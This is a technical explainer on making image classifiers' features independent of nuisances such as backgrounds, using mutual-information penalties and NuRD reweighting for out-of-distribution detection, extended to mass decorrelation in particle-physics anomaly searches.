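A high lower bound means that r(x) certainly contains information about the nuisance, but a low one means either that the information is gone or that the critic can't extract it. Training that minimises the bound both removes information and makes what remains harder for the critic to extract.

Let a and z be independent fair bits, where z represents the background and a represents some other feature of the image. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, r = (a, a XOR z), where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree.

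| a | z | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |

The background z is 0 when the two coordinates of the representation r agree and 1 when they differ, so r determines z and the true mutual information is 1 bit. But each coordinate alone is a fair coin flip, whatever the background. A linear critic converts a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability. Its cross-entropy loss is lowest when both weights are zero, so it gives every image a probability of 50%. The estimate is the entropy of z minus this loss, or 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Because the critic's output no longer depends on r, the encoder gets no gradient from it, and training has no further effect on the background information in r. A critic with one small hidden layer could represent the rule and recover the full bit.

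The CLUB formula doesn't help if it uses the same linear critic. That critic assigns a probability of 50% everywhere, so the average log-probabilities over true and shuffled pairs are equal and the supposed upper bound is also 0. A critic that has learned the rule and assigns 99% probability to the correct background overestimates the mutual information, at 3.3 bits.

MMD depends on the kernel in much the same way. If the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, with d the distance between two representations, then in this example

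$$\text{MMD}^2=\big(1-e^{-1/2\sigma^2}\big)^2.$$

This gives 0.155 for σ = 1 but only 0.000025 for σ = 10, so if the kernel is too wide, the value is close to zero even when r completely determines the nuisance.

The hidden bit still adds variation to every distance score, whether or not a linear critic can interpret it.

### What fresh classifiers recover

A simple check is to freeze the encoder after training and train a new classifier to predict the nuisance from r(x). Elazar and Goldberg did this with networks that predicted either the sentiment of a Twitter message or whether it mentioned another user. The networks were trained against an adversary to remove information about the author's race, gender or age. Each attribute was evenly split, so guessing would give 50%. During training the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%. The table shows the accuracy of the new classifiers.

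| Task | Attribute | Accuracy without an adversary | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The fresh classifiers had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same messages, so the XOR problem of too simple a critic can't be the main explanation. They had an advantage because their features were fixed, while the adversary's changed at every step. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and stronger weights. All helped somewhat, but none removed the attributes completely. The leaks are modest in absolute terms. An accuracy of 63.1% on an even split implies at least about 0.05 bits of information.

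Moyer and colleagues found a larger leak in census records, where the attribute was gender. A fresh classifier recovered it with 88.8% accuracy after adversarial training and 77.6% after training with their upper bound. Always guessing the more common gender gives 67.5%, so both methods left some information behind. They could not reproduce the low leakage originally reported for the adversarial method, and say they may have built a stronger test.

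In more recent work on out-of-distribution detection, Zhang and Ranganath also ran their decision-tree test on networks trained with the penalty. The test uses a different kind of model from the critic. The figures are AUROC for predicting the nuisance, with λ = 1 for the penalty.

| Data set | ρ | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.7 | 100% | 91% |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.9 | 100% | 96% |
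| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 92% | 74% |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 93% | 74% |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 85% | 67% |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 88% | 72% |

Even with a critic retrained at every step, the features remain far from independent of the nuisance. On Coloured MNIST, the trees still recover the colour almost every time. Any gain in detection from these networks therefore comes from removing only part of the nuisance information. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that removing more would improve feature-based detection further.

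Such tests need balanced data because bird type alone predicts the background with 95% accuracy in the original Waterbirds set. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their fresh classifiers on balanced data for this reason.

### How many samples a bound requires

Large amounts of information are difficult to measure at all. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that is correct 99% of the time, whatever the data distribution. They prove that with probability at least 96% its answer is no higher than

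$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

MINE's bound shows why a limit exists. It contains the average of $e^{T}$ over shuffled pairs, and a single rare pair with a very large T can dominate this average. An event with a probability of one in N is absent from N samples at least a quarter of the time, so a reliable bound has to allow for rare pairs missing from the sample. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE gives accurate estimates with moderate sample sizes.

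The limit causes no problem for a nuisance with two values, because the information can't exceed one bit, but it matters when z is an image. In Puli and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, the border consists of 35,280 colour values and the training set has 3,510 images, so no such procedure could reliably certify more than about 31 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion images. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) derives the same exponential relation between information and sample size.

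The limit applies only to estimates that come with a guarantee, and an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. The limit also matters less as training succeeds and the true information falls. The remaining question is then whether the information is close to zero, and no lower bound can show that it is, however many samples are used.

### Choosing λ without OOD examples

Choosing the λ that best detects a particular collection of OOD images is risky, because nobody knows in advance what novel inputs a detector will meet, and a λ tuned on boats may not suit aeroplanes. Zhang and Ranganath set λ = 1 in all their main experiments, as did Puli and colleagues. Both groups also used only held-out ID data, reweighted so that label and nuisance were independent, to choose which version of a network to keep.

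The total loss can't be used to compare values of λ, because changing λ changes what the total measures. Choosing λ by classification loss alone tends to give a small value, since that loss doesn't measure leakage. It is more informative to train with several values and, for each, measure accuracy on balanced ID data and how well fresh classifiers recover the nuisance. One can then raise λ as long as leakage falls and accuracy holds. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, values up to 5 were workable, but above 5 the main task became so unstable that its accuracy stayed at chance.

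On the original Waterbirds data, too large a λ removes information about the bird as well as the background from the representation. A representation that records only the bird type can achieve zero classification loss, but it carries 0.54 bits of information about the background. A constant representation, which is the same for every image, carries no information about the background but has a classification loss of 0.78 bits, the uncertainty about the bird type. When λ exceeds about 1.45, the constant representation has the lower objective. Reweighting the data before computing the penalty avoids this, because the bird type then carries no information about the background.

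## Separating the label from the nuisance before penalising

A large λ removes information about the bird along with the background because the two are correlated in the training data, and no improvement in the critic can prevent this. If a representation r is independent of the nuisance z, then

$$I(r;y)\le I(r;y,z)=I(r;z)+I(r;y\mid z)=I(r;y\mid z)\le H(y\mid z).$$

The first step holds because r carries at least as much information about y and z together as about y alone. The chain rule splits this joint information into I(r; z) and I(r; y | z). I(r; z) is zero because r and z are independent, and I(r; y | z) is at most H(y | z), the uncertainty about the label once we know the nuisance.

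Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 90% of each appear on their usual background. The uncertainty about the bird type is 1 bit, and knowing the background reduces it to 0.47 bits. A representation that is independent of the background can therefore keep at most 0.47 bits of information about the bird type. In the original Waterbirds data, the uncertainty about the bird type is 0.78 bits and the limit is 0.24 bits.

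The bound is loose. In the balanced example, the exact maximum is 0.2 bits, and accuracy can't exceed 60%. A prediction that is independent of the background has to be "waterbird" equally often on water and on land. If it is "waterbird" for half the pictures on each background, then half the pictures on water are labelled "landbird". Only 10% of the pictures on water show landbirds, so at least 40% of the predictions there are wrong. The same happens on land, and no other split does better. A classifier that used only the background would be right 90% of the time. Even a classifier that labelled every bird correctly would violate the independence requirement, because it would predict "waterbird" nine times as often on water as on land.

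Zhang and Ranganath call this requirement naive independence. The more strongly the label and nuisance are correlated, the less information about the label can be kept. The limit is 0.88 bits when the two agree 70% of the time, 0.08 bits when they agree 99% of the time, and zero when they always agree.

### Reweighting the data

In 2021, Puli and colleagues proposed to break the correlation first and apply the penalty afterwards. They called the method nuisance-randomised distillation, or NuRD, and designed it for classification. Its first step replaces the training distribution with one in which label and nuisance are independent:

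$$p_{\perp}(x,y,z)=p(x\mid y,z)\,p(y)\,p(z)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)}\;p(x,y,z).$$

Each training image gets the weight p(y)/p(y | z), which changes its share of the data but leaves the image itself unaltered. In the balanced example, an image whose bird and background match gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a mismatched image, such as a waterbird on land, gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Among 1,000 images, the 900 matching ones and the 100 mismatched ones then each have a total weight of 500, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

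Weighting makes averages noisier, because a few images now dominate them. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which comes to 36% of the images here. An average over 1,000 weighted images is about as precise as an average over 360 unweighted ones. With 70% agreement, the figure is 84%.

For the original Waterbirds data, each weight is the expected count, shown in brackets in the table of training images near the start, divided by the actual count. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 288/1,057 = 0.27, and a waterbird on land gets 825/56 = 14.7. The effective sample size is about 1,190, compared with 4,795 actual images, and 56 photographs account for 17% of the total weight. If training draws batches of 128 images in proportion to these weights, an average batch contains 22 waterbirds on land instead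 of one or two, but they always come from the same 56 photographs.

The method requires every label to occur with every nuisance value. If the data contained no waterbirds on land, no weight could create them.

When the nuisance has many values, for instance because z is an image, counting combinations doesn't work, so a network has to estimate p(y | z). A flexible network can memorise its training images and give every correct label a probability of 1. The weights then reduce to p(y), which leaves the correlation in place. Puli and colleagues therefore split the data into several parts and compute the weights for each part with a network trained on the others. They also tried training a model to generate images for any chosen combination of bird and background. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because the training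 set was small.

### What reweighting leaves in the features

Under p⊥ the background alone doesn't help to predict the bird, so a classifier trained on the weighted data is less likely to rely on it. Puli and colleagues prove that if the image fully reveals the nuisance, the ideal classifier p⊥(y | x) has a log loss no worse than that of guessing from the base rates. This guarantee, which ordinary training lacks, holds whatever the correlation in the test data, even if it is the reverse of the one in training.

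The guarantee can fail when the input only partly reveals the nuisance. Puli and colleagues give an example with two measurements, $x_1=y-z+\text{noise}$ and $x_2=y+z+\text{noise}$, where y is 0 or 1. Both measurements mix label and nuisance, so both still help to predict y after reweighting, but how they help depends on the distribution of z. Only their sum, in which z cancels, predicts y equally well however y and z are correlated. The researchers trained on data in which z averaged 0.5 for one label and −0.5 for the other, then tested on data in which the averages were −0.9 and 0.9. Ordinary training reached 84% accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution and 39% on the test data. NuRD, including the penalty described below, reached 58% on the test data, close to the 62% achieved by the best linear feature that ignores z.

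Reweighting also doesn't remove the background from r(x). When Zhang and Ranganath applied their decision-tree test to reweighted Waterbirds networks at ρ = 0.9, the trees still predicted the background with an AUROC of 93%, the same as after ordinary training. The output layer can learn to ignore features that the earlier layers still compute. This helps an output-based score, but a distance score still uses all the features.

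### The joint penalty

The second step of NuRD, distillation, therefore adds a penalty on the weighted data:

$$\min\;\mathcal{L}_{p_\perp}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,I_{p_\perp}\big(z;\,r(x),y\big).$$

The penalty measures how much the representation and the label together reveal about the nuisance. It is zero only under joint independence, meaning that the pair (r(x), y) is independent of z under p⊥. The chain rule gives two ways to read it:

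$$I_{p_\perp}(z;r,y)=I_{p_\perp}(z;r)+I_{p_\perp}(z;y\mid r)=I_{p_\perp}(z;r\mid y).$$

The last expression is the information about the background within each class. It equals the whole penalty because the label alone carries no information about the background under p⊥. A representation that records only the bird type therefore has a penalty of zero.

Puli and colleagues first considered penalising only the I(z; y | r) term of the middle expression, which is the term their theoretical guarantee requires. But a representation that records only whether there is water in the picture also sets this term to zero, even though it is useless for recognising birds. Training can get stuck near such a representation, because adding a little information about the bird at first raises the penalty by more than it lowers the classification loss. Penalising I(z; r) as well prevents this.

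The critic from the previous section now receives the label along with r(x) and trains on the weighted data. On Waterbirds, it predicts a land or water background from the features and the bird type. The bird type alone doesn't help it in the weighted data, so if it beats the base rate, the features must be contributing.

### The same condition in the original data

If every label occurs with every nuisance value, joint independence under p⊥ is equivalent to $r(x)\perp z\mid y$ in the original, unweighted data. The argument takes three steps:

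1. The weights depend only on y and z, so they don't change how r is distributed among, say, waterbirds on land. The distribution p(r | y, z) is the same in both data sets.
2. Conditional independence means that p(r | y, z) doesn't vary with z. If this is true in one data set, it is true in the other, because both contain the same combinations.
3. Under p⊥, y is independent of z. Together with conditional independence, this makes the pair (r, y) independent of z. The converse follows because joint independence always implies conditional independence.

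For Waterbirds, the condition requires the features of the 56 waterbirds on land to have the same distribution as those of the 1,057 on water, and likewise for the landbirds.

Since the condition is the same, one could skip the weights and penalise I(z; r | y) on the original data. The two approaches differ whenever the penalty is above zero, which it always is in practice. In the balanced example with 90% agreement, a representation that fully reveals the background carries 0.47 bits about it within each class of the original data, but 1 bit under p⊥. With the same λ, the weighted penalty is therefore about twice as high for the same representation. The classification loss also differs, because using any remaining background information still lowers it on unweighted data.

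### Why marginal independence is not enough

One could also reweight the data and penalise only I(z; r), leaving out the label. Zhang and Ranganath rule this out with the counterexample described near the start. In it, y and z are uniform between 0 and 1, and the representation is their sum, minus 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1.

A familiar input with y = 0.7 and z = 0.6 has a sum of 1.3, so its representation is 0.3. A novel input with y = −0.3 and the same nuisance value, z = 0.6, has a sum of 0.3, so its representation is also 0.3. Any score computed from r is therefore the same for both inputs, although their labels are far apart and only one of the labels is familiar.

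The marginal penalty is zero for this representation, but the joint penalty is not, because anyone who knows that y = 0.7 and r = 0.3 can infer that z = 0.6. Since z is continuous here, the information is infinite. The best possible detector on this representation has an AUROC of 83%.

When Zhang and Ranganath compared the two penalties on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9, the marginal penalty also did worse.

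### Results for classification

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on a version of Waterbirds in which the correlation between bird type and background reverses between training and test. In training, 90% of the birds appeared on their usual background, and in the test, 90% appeared on the other one. Accuracy on the test images rose from 66% with ordinary training to 83% with NuRD, using image borders as the nuisance. A classifier trained on data without the correlation reached 90%. On held-out images with the training correlation, where the background helps predict the label, accuracy was 91% with ordinary training and 85% with NuRD.

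They also combined chest X-rays from two collections, with 90% of the pneumonia cases coming from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other, and again reversed these proportions for the test. Models trained the ordinary way classified 37% of the test X-rays correctly, which is worse than guessing, while models trained with NuRD classified 61% correctly. They note that neither figure is high enough for clinical use.

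### Results for output-based detection

In 2023, Zhang and Ranganath applied the method to detection. They used reweighting alone for output-based scores and added the joint penalty for the Mahalanobis distance. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a small four-layer network on coloured MNIST, each at ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9, usually with five training runs. The validation data had the same correlation as the training data, so model selection used no examples from a balanced distribution. On Waterbirds, the weights also balanced the waterbird and landbird classes.

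With reweighting, maximum softmax probability detected shared-nuisance inputs better on all three data sets. The other output-based scores also improved, except for energy on coloured MNIST. On Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, the energy score's AUROC rose from 82.1% to 86.9%.

Zhang and Ranganath call this rise statistically significant. Each average comes from four runs and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the runs are independent, the rise is 2.1 times its standard error, which is borderline for so few runs. The consistency across data sets and scores is stronger evidence than this one comparison.

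They also measured classification accuracy on balanced test data, where the background doesn't help:

| Data set | ρ | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Reweighting and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.7 | 69.7% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.9 | 48.9% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 93.1% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 89.4% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 89.1% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
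| CelebA | 0.9 | 84.7% | 89.0% | 88.6% |

The largest gain is on coloured MNIST at ρ = 0.9, where the ordinary classifier relies on colour and does no better than chance once colour is uninformative. Zhang and Ranganath argue from results like this that classifiers which depend less on the nuisance are also better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. But on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, reweighting improved detection without improving balanced accuracy.

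The two-class example from earlier shows how this can happen. In it, the bird contributed 4 to the difference between the logits and the background contributed 3, so a duck on land scored 1 and a boat on water scored 3. If reweighting cuts the background's contribution to 1, the duck scores 3 and the boat scores 1. The classifier is right about the duck both times, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the detector now flags the boat before the duck.

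Instead of weighting the images, one can discard some until all four combinations of label and background are equally common. In the original Waterbirds data, this would leave 4 × 56 = 224 images. Zhang and Ranganath tried it on their own version of the dataset at ρ = 0.9. Output-based detection was about as good as with reweighting, but distance-based detection and balanced accuracy were worse.

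### Comparison with domain-generalisation methods

Zhang and Ranganath compare their result with five methods from a field called domain generalisation, the same five that Ming and colleagues found did not help. All figures are for the energy score on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, with standard errors over four runs.

| Training method | What it does | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Ming and colleagues) | Minimises average error | 81.0% ± 2.2 |
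| IRM | Looks for features on which one output layer is optimal in every environment | 81.3% ± 2.6 |
| REx | Penalises differences in loss between environments | 81.3% ± 2.5 |
| GDRO | Minimises the loss of the worst group | 82.9% ± 2.3 |
| DANN | Makes features independent of the environment | 81.1% ± 3.1 |
| CDANN | Does so within each class | 82.1% ± 1.8 |
| Ordinary training (Zhang and Ranganath) | Minimises average error | 82.1% ± 1.6 |
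| Reweighting | Makes label and nuisance independent | 86.9% ± 1.6 |

The five methods gain at most 2 points over ordinary training in the same experiment, which is less than one standard error. Reweighting gains 4.7 points over its own baseline. It leads GDRO by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 2.8, so the table alone doesn't establish that reweighting is better.

Zhang and Ranganath's explanation, that the backgrounds themselves served as environments, applies to each method differently. With backgrounds as environments, the requirement of IRM (invariant risk minimisation) rules out almost nothing. If the features reveal the background, a flexible enough output layer can be optimal on both the water and the land pictures, so a classifier that uses the background already meets the requirement. REx (risk extrapolation) has a similar weakness, since a classifier can have the same loss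 on water as on land while using the background in both.

GDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. If the groups are the two backgrounds, it can change the share of water pictures in training but not the share of waterbirds among them, which creates the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues originally defined groups by label and background together, which avoids this problem. But the code that Ming and colleagues used required every environment to contain all classes, so a group couldn't contain only waterbirds on land. Even with the right groups, if the worst group can't improve any further, improving the others doesn't lower the loss that GDRO minimises. This is a drawback for output-based detection, which benefits from high confidence on every familiar input.

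DANN trains the features against a critic that predicts the environment, so when the environments are backgrounds, it imposes naive independence between the features and the background. If the classes are balanced and the label agrees with the background 70% of the time, full independence would cap accuracy at 80%. DANN's AUROC was close to the baseline's, which may mean that training enforced independence only loosely.

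CDANN, the within-class version, is the hardest to dismiss because it requires $r(x)\perp z\mid y$, the same condition the joint penalty imposes. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the two methods would make identical predictions if both met this condition exactly with the same representation. They object to CDANN because Puli and colleagues proved that the condition can force a classifier to discard useful information.

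The example in the proof can be restated with birds. Bird type and background are independent, and each takes two equally common values. The only visible feature of the bird is its beak, which identifies the type correctly 90% of the time on land. On water, reflections make the beak pure noise. A classifier that sees both beak and background is right 90% of the time on land and 50% on water, or 70% on average. If the features must have the same distribution on land and on water within each class, they can't depend on bird type on land, because they can't on water. Accuracy then falls to 50%.

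This objection applies equally to the joint penalty. It supports Zhang and Ranganath's advice to leave the penalty out when the detector uses the classifier's outputs, but it doesn't show that their penalty is better than CDANN when the detector uses distances. The published comparison covers only the energy score.

### Results for distance-based detection

Unlike reweighting alone, the joint penalty removed part of the background information from the features, as the decision-tree results in the previous section showed. Mahalanobis detection of shared-nuisance inputs also generally improved. Zhang and Ranganath report statistically significant gains on Waterbirds at both correlations and on CelebA at ρ = 0.7. On CelebA at ρ = 0.9 the results varied too much between runs to be conclusive, and coloured MNIST was an exception. They show these results in bar charts without printed values, so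 the gains are hard to quantify or compare with the 4.7 points for the energy score.

The table gives exact AUROC figures for fully new inputs. For Waterbirds and CelebA, these inputs were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection.

| Data set | ρ | Score | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Reweighting and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | Softmax | 97.0% | 97.1% | 90.6% |
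| Waterbirds | 0.7 | Distance | 98.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | Softmax | 91.5% | 96.3% | 69.8% |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | Distance | 99.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| CelebA | 0.7 | Softmax | 94.5% | 94.4% | 86.8% |
| CelebA | 0.7 | Distance | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| CelebA | 0.9 | Softmax | 94.1% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| CelebA | 0.9 | Distance | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

With the penalty, the distance score separated house numbers from familiar images perfectly, although it had little room to improve. The softmax score got worse in all four cases. The largest loss was on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9, where adding the penalty to reweighting cut the score's AUROC from 96.3% to 69.8%. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the losses to optimisation difficulties that produced a worse classifier. The losses are hard to detect from accuracy on known classes, which fell only from 90.9% to 90.0% in the case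 with the largest loss.

The training method therefore has to suit the detector. When Zhang and Ranganath swapped the pairings, using the penalty with softmax scores and reweighting alone with distances, they found no consistent benefit. Combining an output-based score with a distance-based one may require two networks.

### Variation between generated data sets

Baseline results on Waterbirds depend heavily on the random seed that generates the images, so Zhang and Ranganath repeated their comparison on three more versions of the data. The absolute figures varied a lot, but reweighting still improved output-based detection, and reweighting with the penalty still generally improved distance-based detection. These results support the direction of the effect more than its size. The standard errors in the main results reflect only the variation between training runs on one generated data set,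 so they understate how much a gain such as the 4.7 points could vary between data sets.

Later benchmarks have added little to this evidence. In 2025, Zohrabi and colleagues compared detectors on Waterbirds, CelebA and three other collections with spurious correlations. Their main comparison includes only methods applied to an already trained network, so it doesn't test whether reweighting or the joint penalty would also help on the newer collections.

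## Nuisances that vary continuously: particle mass and input scale

In Waterbirds the nuisance has two values, so counting four kinds of image is enough to find the weights. Many nuisances vary continuously, such as the mass of a jet, a narrow spray of particles produced when protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider. Most jets come from quarks and gluons. Physicists call these jets QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks. Heavier particles can also decay into a jet, whose mass is then close to the particle's own, which is about 80 GeV (the field's unit of mass) for a W boson, 91 GeV for a Z boson and 173 GeV for a top quark.

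Physicists search for an unknown particle by looking for a bump in an otherwise smooth distribution of masses. If the particle is rare, QCD jets hide the bump, so physicists first use an OOD detector to discard ordinary jets and then examine the masses of the flagged ones. In *Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning*, Gandrakota, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a detector with NuRD's reweighting and joint penalty. The team includes Zhang, Puli and Ranganath, so the study extends their earlier work and doesn't test it independently.

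### How a detector creates a false bump

Suppose 20,000 ordinary jets fall in one narrow range of masses. A detector that flags 1% of jets at every mass will flag about 200 of them, with a standard deviation of about 14. A detector that responds to mass might instead flag 1.5% in this range, or about 300 jets. Although no new particle is present, the excess is about seven standard deviations, and physicists usually claim a discovery at five.

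Physicists call this distortion sculpting. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) explains that it arises easily because the number of events falls steeply with mass. Heavy events are rare, so a detector that looks for rare events tends to flag them.

Unlike the background of a bird photograph, mass matters a great deal to the search. The detector has to ignore it so that the later test on mass stays valid. Gandrakota and colleagues therefore call mass a search feature rather than a nuisance, but it plays the role of z.

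The detector doesn't have to leave the overall mass distribution unchanged. It is enough if, within each known process y, flagging is independent of mass. The flagged jets then have the distribution

$$p(z\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\sum_y p(z\mid y)\,p(\text{flagged}\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_y p(\text{flagged}\mid y)\,p(y)}.$$

Suppose 95% of jets are QCD jets and 5% come from W or Z bosons, and the detector flags 1% of the QCD jets and 4% of the W and Z jets. W and Z jets then make up 17% of the flagged jets, and their mass peak becomes more prominent. Physicists can predict this change because they know the mass distribution of each process from theory and simulation, and can measure how often the detector flags jets from each process. The prediction requires $r(x)\perp z\mid y$, which the joint penalty encourages.

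### Weights, shuffled masses and scores

Each input is a 50 × 50 image of a simulated jet, in which each pixel gives the energy that landed in one cell. The data set has 600,000 jets, half QCD jets and half W or Z jets, and the network learns to tell the two kinds apart.

Gandrakota and colleagues sorted the masses into bins 5 GeV wide and gave each jet in bin i the weight $N/n_i$, where N is the number of jets of its class and $n_i$ is the number of those jets in the bin. If a bin holds 2% of the QCD jets and 20% of the W and Z jets, the weights are 50 and 5. They describe these weights as equivalent to p(y)/p(y | z), which would give 5.5 and 0.55. The ratio is ten to one either way, so mass no longer predicts the class. But the weights $N/n_i$ also give every bin the same total, which flattens the mass distribution and makes the rarest masses count as much as the most common ones.

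Amram and colleagues warn that the weights used for this kind of flattening become too large for training when the density changes by orders of magnitude. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) lists mass regions in which the number of events falls from 14 million in the lowest region to 144 in the highest. One of the detectors in that search reweights jets by momentum, and CMS restricts those weights to between 0.1 and 5.

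Unlike the weights, the critic doesn't require binning the mass. It receives the representation (20 numbers), the label and the mass, and learns to distinguish true triples from shuffled ones. A shuffled triple combines one jet's representation and label with the mass of another jet in the same batch, so a W jet of 82 GeV might get a mass of 140 GeV. If the representation reveals the mass, the critic can detect the mismatch.

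If the features narrow the mass down to one of four equally likely ranges, a shuffled mass falls in the correct range a quarter of the time. Matches are therefore four times as common among true triples as among shuffled ones, and the estimate is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each further halving of the range adds one bit, so the penalty on a continuous nuisance has no upper limit, whereas the penalty on a land or water background is at most one bit.

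The critic trains on a tenth of the data between classifier steps. The trained network provides two scores. The maximum logit score, $-\max_k f_k(x)$, is high when no known process gets a large logit, and the Mahalanobis distance uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. Zhang and Ranganath had advised against the penalty for output-based scores, but here it is also meant to make r(x) independent of mass within each process, which reweighting alone doesn't ensure. Any score computed from r(x) is then independent of mass within each process too.

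### Top-quark jets as the novel class

The test used top-quark jets as OOD inputs and QCD jets as ID inputs. The baseline was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a jet into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the jet from them. It was trained only on QCD jets and gives high scores to jets it reconstructs badly.

| Score | AUROC | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance | Significance improvement |
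|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 88.1% | 0.255 | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| Maximum logit | 91.4% | 0.168 | 24.4 | 2.32 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.4% | 0.118 | 19.1 | 2.23 |

The two middle columns measure sculpting by comparing the mass distribution of all QCD jets with that of the half that the detector scores as most anomalous. Both values would be zero if the distributions matched. Significance improvement is the share of top jets flagged divided by the square root of the share of QCD jets flagged, at the best threshold. A value of 2.32 would turn an excess of two standard deviations into one of about 4.6.

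The distance score has less than half the autoencoder's divergence, at about the same AUROC. Maximum logit detects more top jets but sculpts more than the distance score does. Some sculpting remains with both, which Gandrakota and colleagues attribute to using a penalty rather than a strict constraint.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to the penalty on mass information, because the new detectors, unlike the autoencoder, also learn from labels for two known processes and reweight the data. A run without the penalty would isolate its effect, but the paper reports none. It also gives no error bars, so the 0.3-point difference between the distance score and the autoencoder may be noise.

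The test data also contain no W or Z jets, so the results don't show how often the detector flags them or whether it ignores mass among them, even though a main aim of the method was to handle several known processes. A search usually keeps far fewer than half of its events (CMS keeps at most 10% with its own autoencoder), and sculpting can be worse in the extreme tail of a score.

### Adversaries and mass-dependent thresholds

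An earlier physics paper, *QCD or What?* (Heimel, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2018), added an adversary to an autoencoder trained only on QCD jets. The adversary is trained to predict a jet's mass from the difference between the jet and its reconstruction, and the autoencoder's loss rises when the prediction is accurate. This penalty acts directly on the reconstruction error, which is the detector's score, and the compressed representation can still contain the mass. Because QCD is the only known process, making the score independent of mass overall is the same as making it independent of mass within each process.

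Removing a score's dependence on mass can weaken detection. *Variational Autoencoders for Anomalous Jet Tagging* (2020) reports this trade-off for a penalty on distance correlation, a measure of dependence that needs no critic. At the strongest setting, the score was well decorrelated from mass but detected anomalies poorly. Golling, Nobe and colleagues (2023), in *The Mass-ive Issue*, found the same conflict with several anomaly scores and called it unavoidable, although they tested only variational autoencoders.

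A simpler remedy keeps the score unchanged and varies the threshold with mass. In the CMS search, the relevant mass is the dijet mass, which physicists calculate from a pair of jets to find the mass of a particle that decayed into both. CMS trained a small network to predict, for each dijet mass, the autoencoder score that a fixed share of events, such as 10% or 1%, exceeds. Using this score as the threshold flags the same share of events at every mass. Because a real signal could raise the threshold at its own mass and so escape detection, CMS split the data into four parts, set the thresholds for each part from the other three, and smoothed them with a cubic polynomial. In simulation, the flagged events then had nearly the same mass distribution as the full sample.

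If the score is a sum a(z) + b(x), where b is independent of mass, the threshold becomes a(z) plus a constant, which cancels the effect of mass exactly. If mass affects the score in a more complicated way, the threshold still equalises the share of events flagged at each mass, but when the events come from a mix of known processes, the share flagged within each process can still vary with mass. The method also requires z for every new input. Some particle searches measure mass anyway, but a bird detector would have to determine the background of each photograph before setting a threshold. Gandrakota and colleagues point out that one can add such thresholds to any detector, including theirs.

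Thresholds are harder to use when the detector learns from the data being searched, because its behaviour changes with those data. These weakly supervised methods train a classifier to separate events inside a mass window from a sample that represents the background. If the window contains a new particle, the classifier can learn to recognise it. But if the features reveal the mass, the classifier can separate the two samples even when there is no new particle, which creates a bump in that window.

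### Decorrelated detectors in 2025 and 2026

Benne, Hein and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to this problem in *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC*. They trained the critic on events outside the window, where there should be almost no signal. One version of the critic predicts whether an event lies below or above the window, and the other predicts the mass. They ran both versions on simulated collisions, with and without ΔR as an input. ΔR is the angular distance between the two jets, and it correlates strongly with dijet mass.

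With an ideal background sample, adding ΔR increased the measure of sculpting more than tenfold. The below-or-above critic brought it back near chance level and essentially preserved detection. The critic that predicts mass left somewhat more sculpting and needed more signal events before detection improved. These results are better than the earlier autoencoder results, so a large loss of detection isn't inevitable for every detector, at least when features other than mass distinguish the signal.

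The hardest case was CWoLa Hunting, a method that uses the events next to the window as its background sample. With ΔR, it could barely detect the signal. The below-or-above critic didn't remove the false bump at any λ from 0.02 to 5, while the mass-predicting critic removed it in five runs out of ten. Benne and colleagues don't explain the difference. The classifier may be using a feature that measures distance from the centre of the window. Such a feature would help it separate the window from its surroundings, but the below-or-above critic would learn little from it because it takes the same values on both sides. The mass-predicting critic could learn more, because most events at a given distance lie on the low-mass side.

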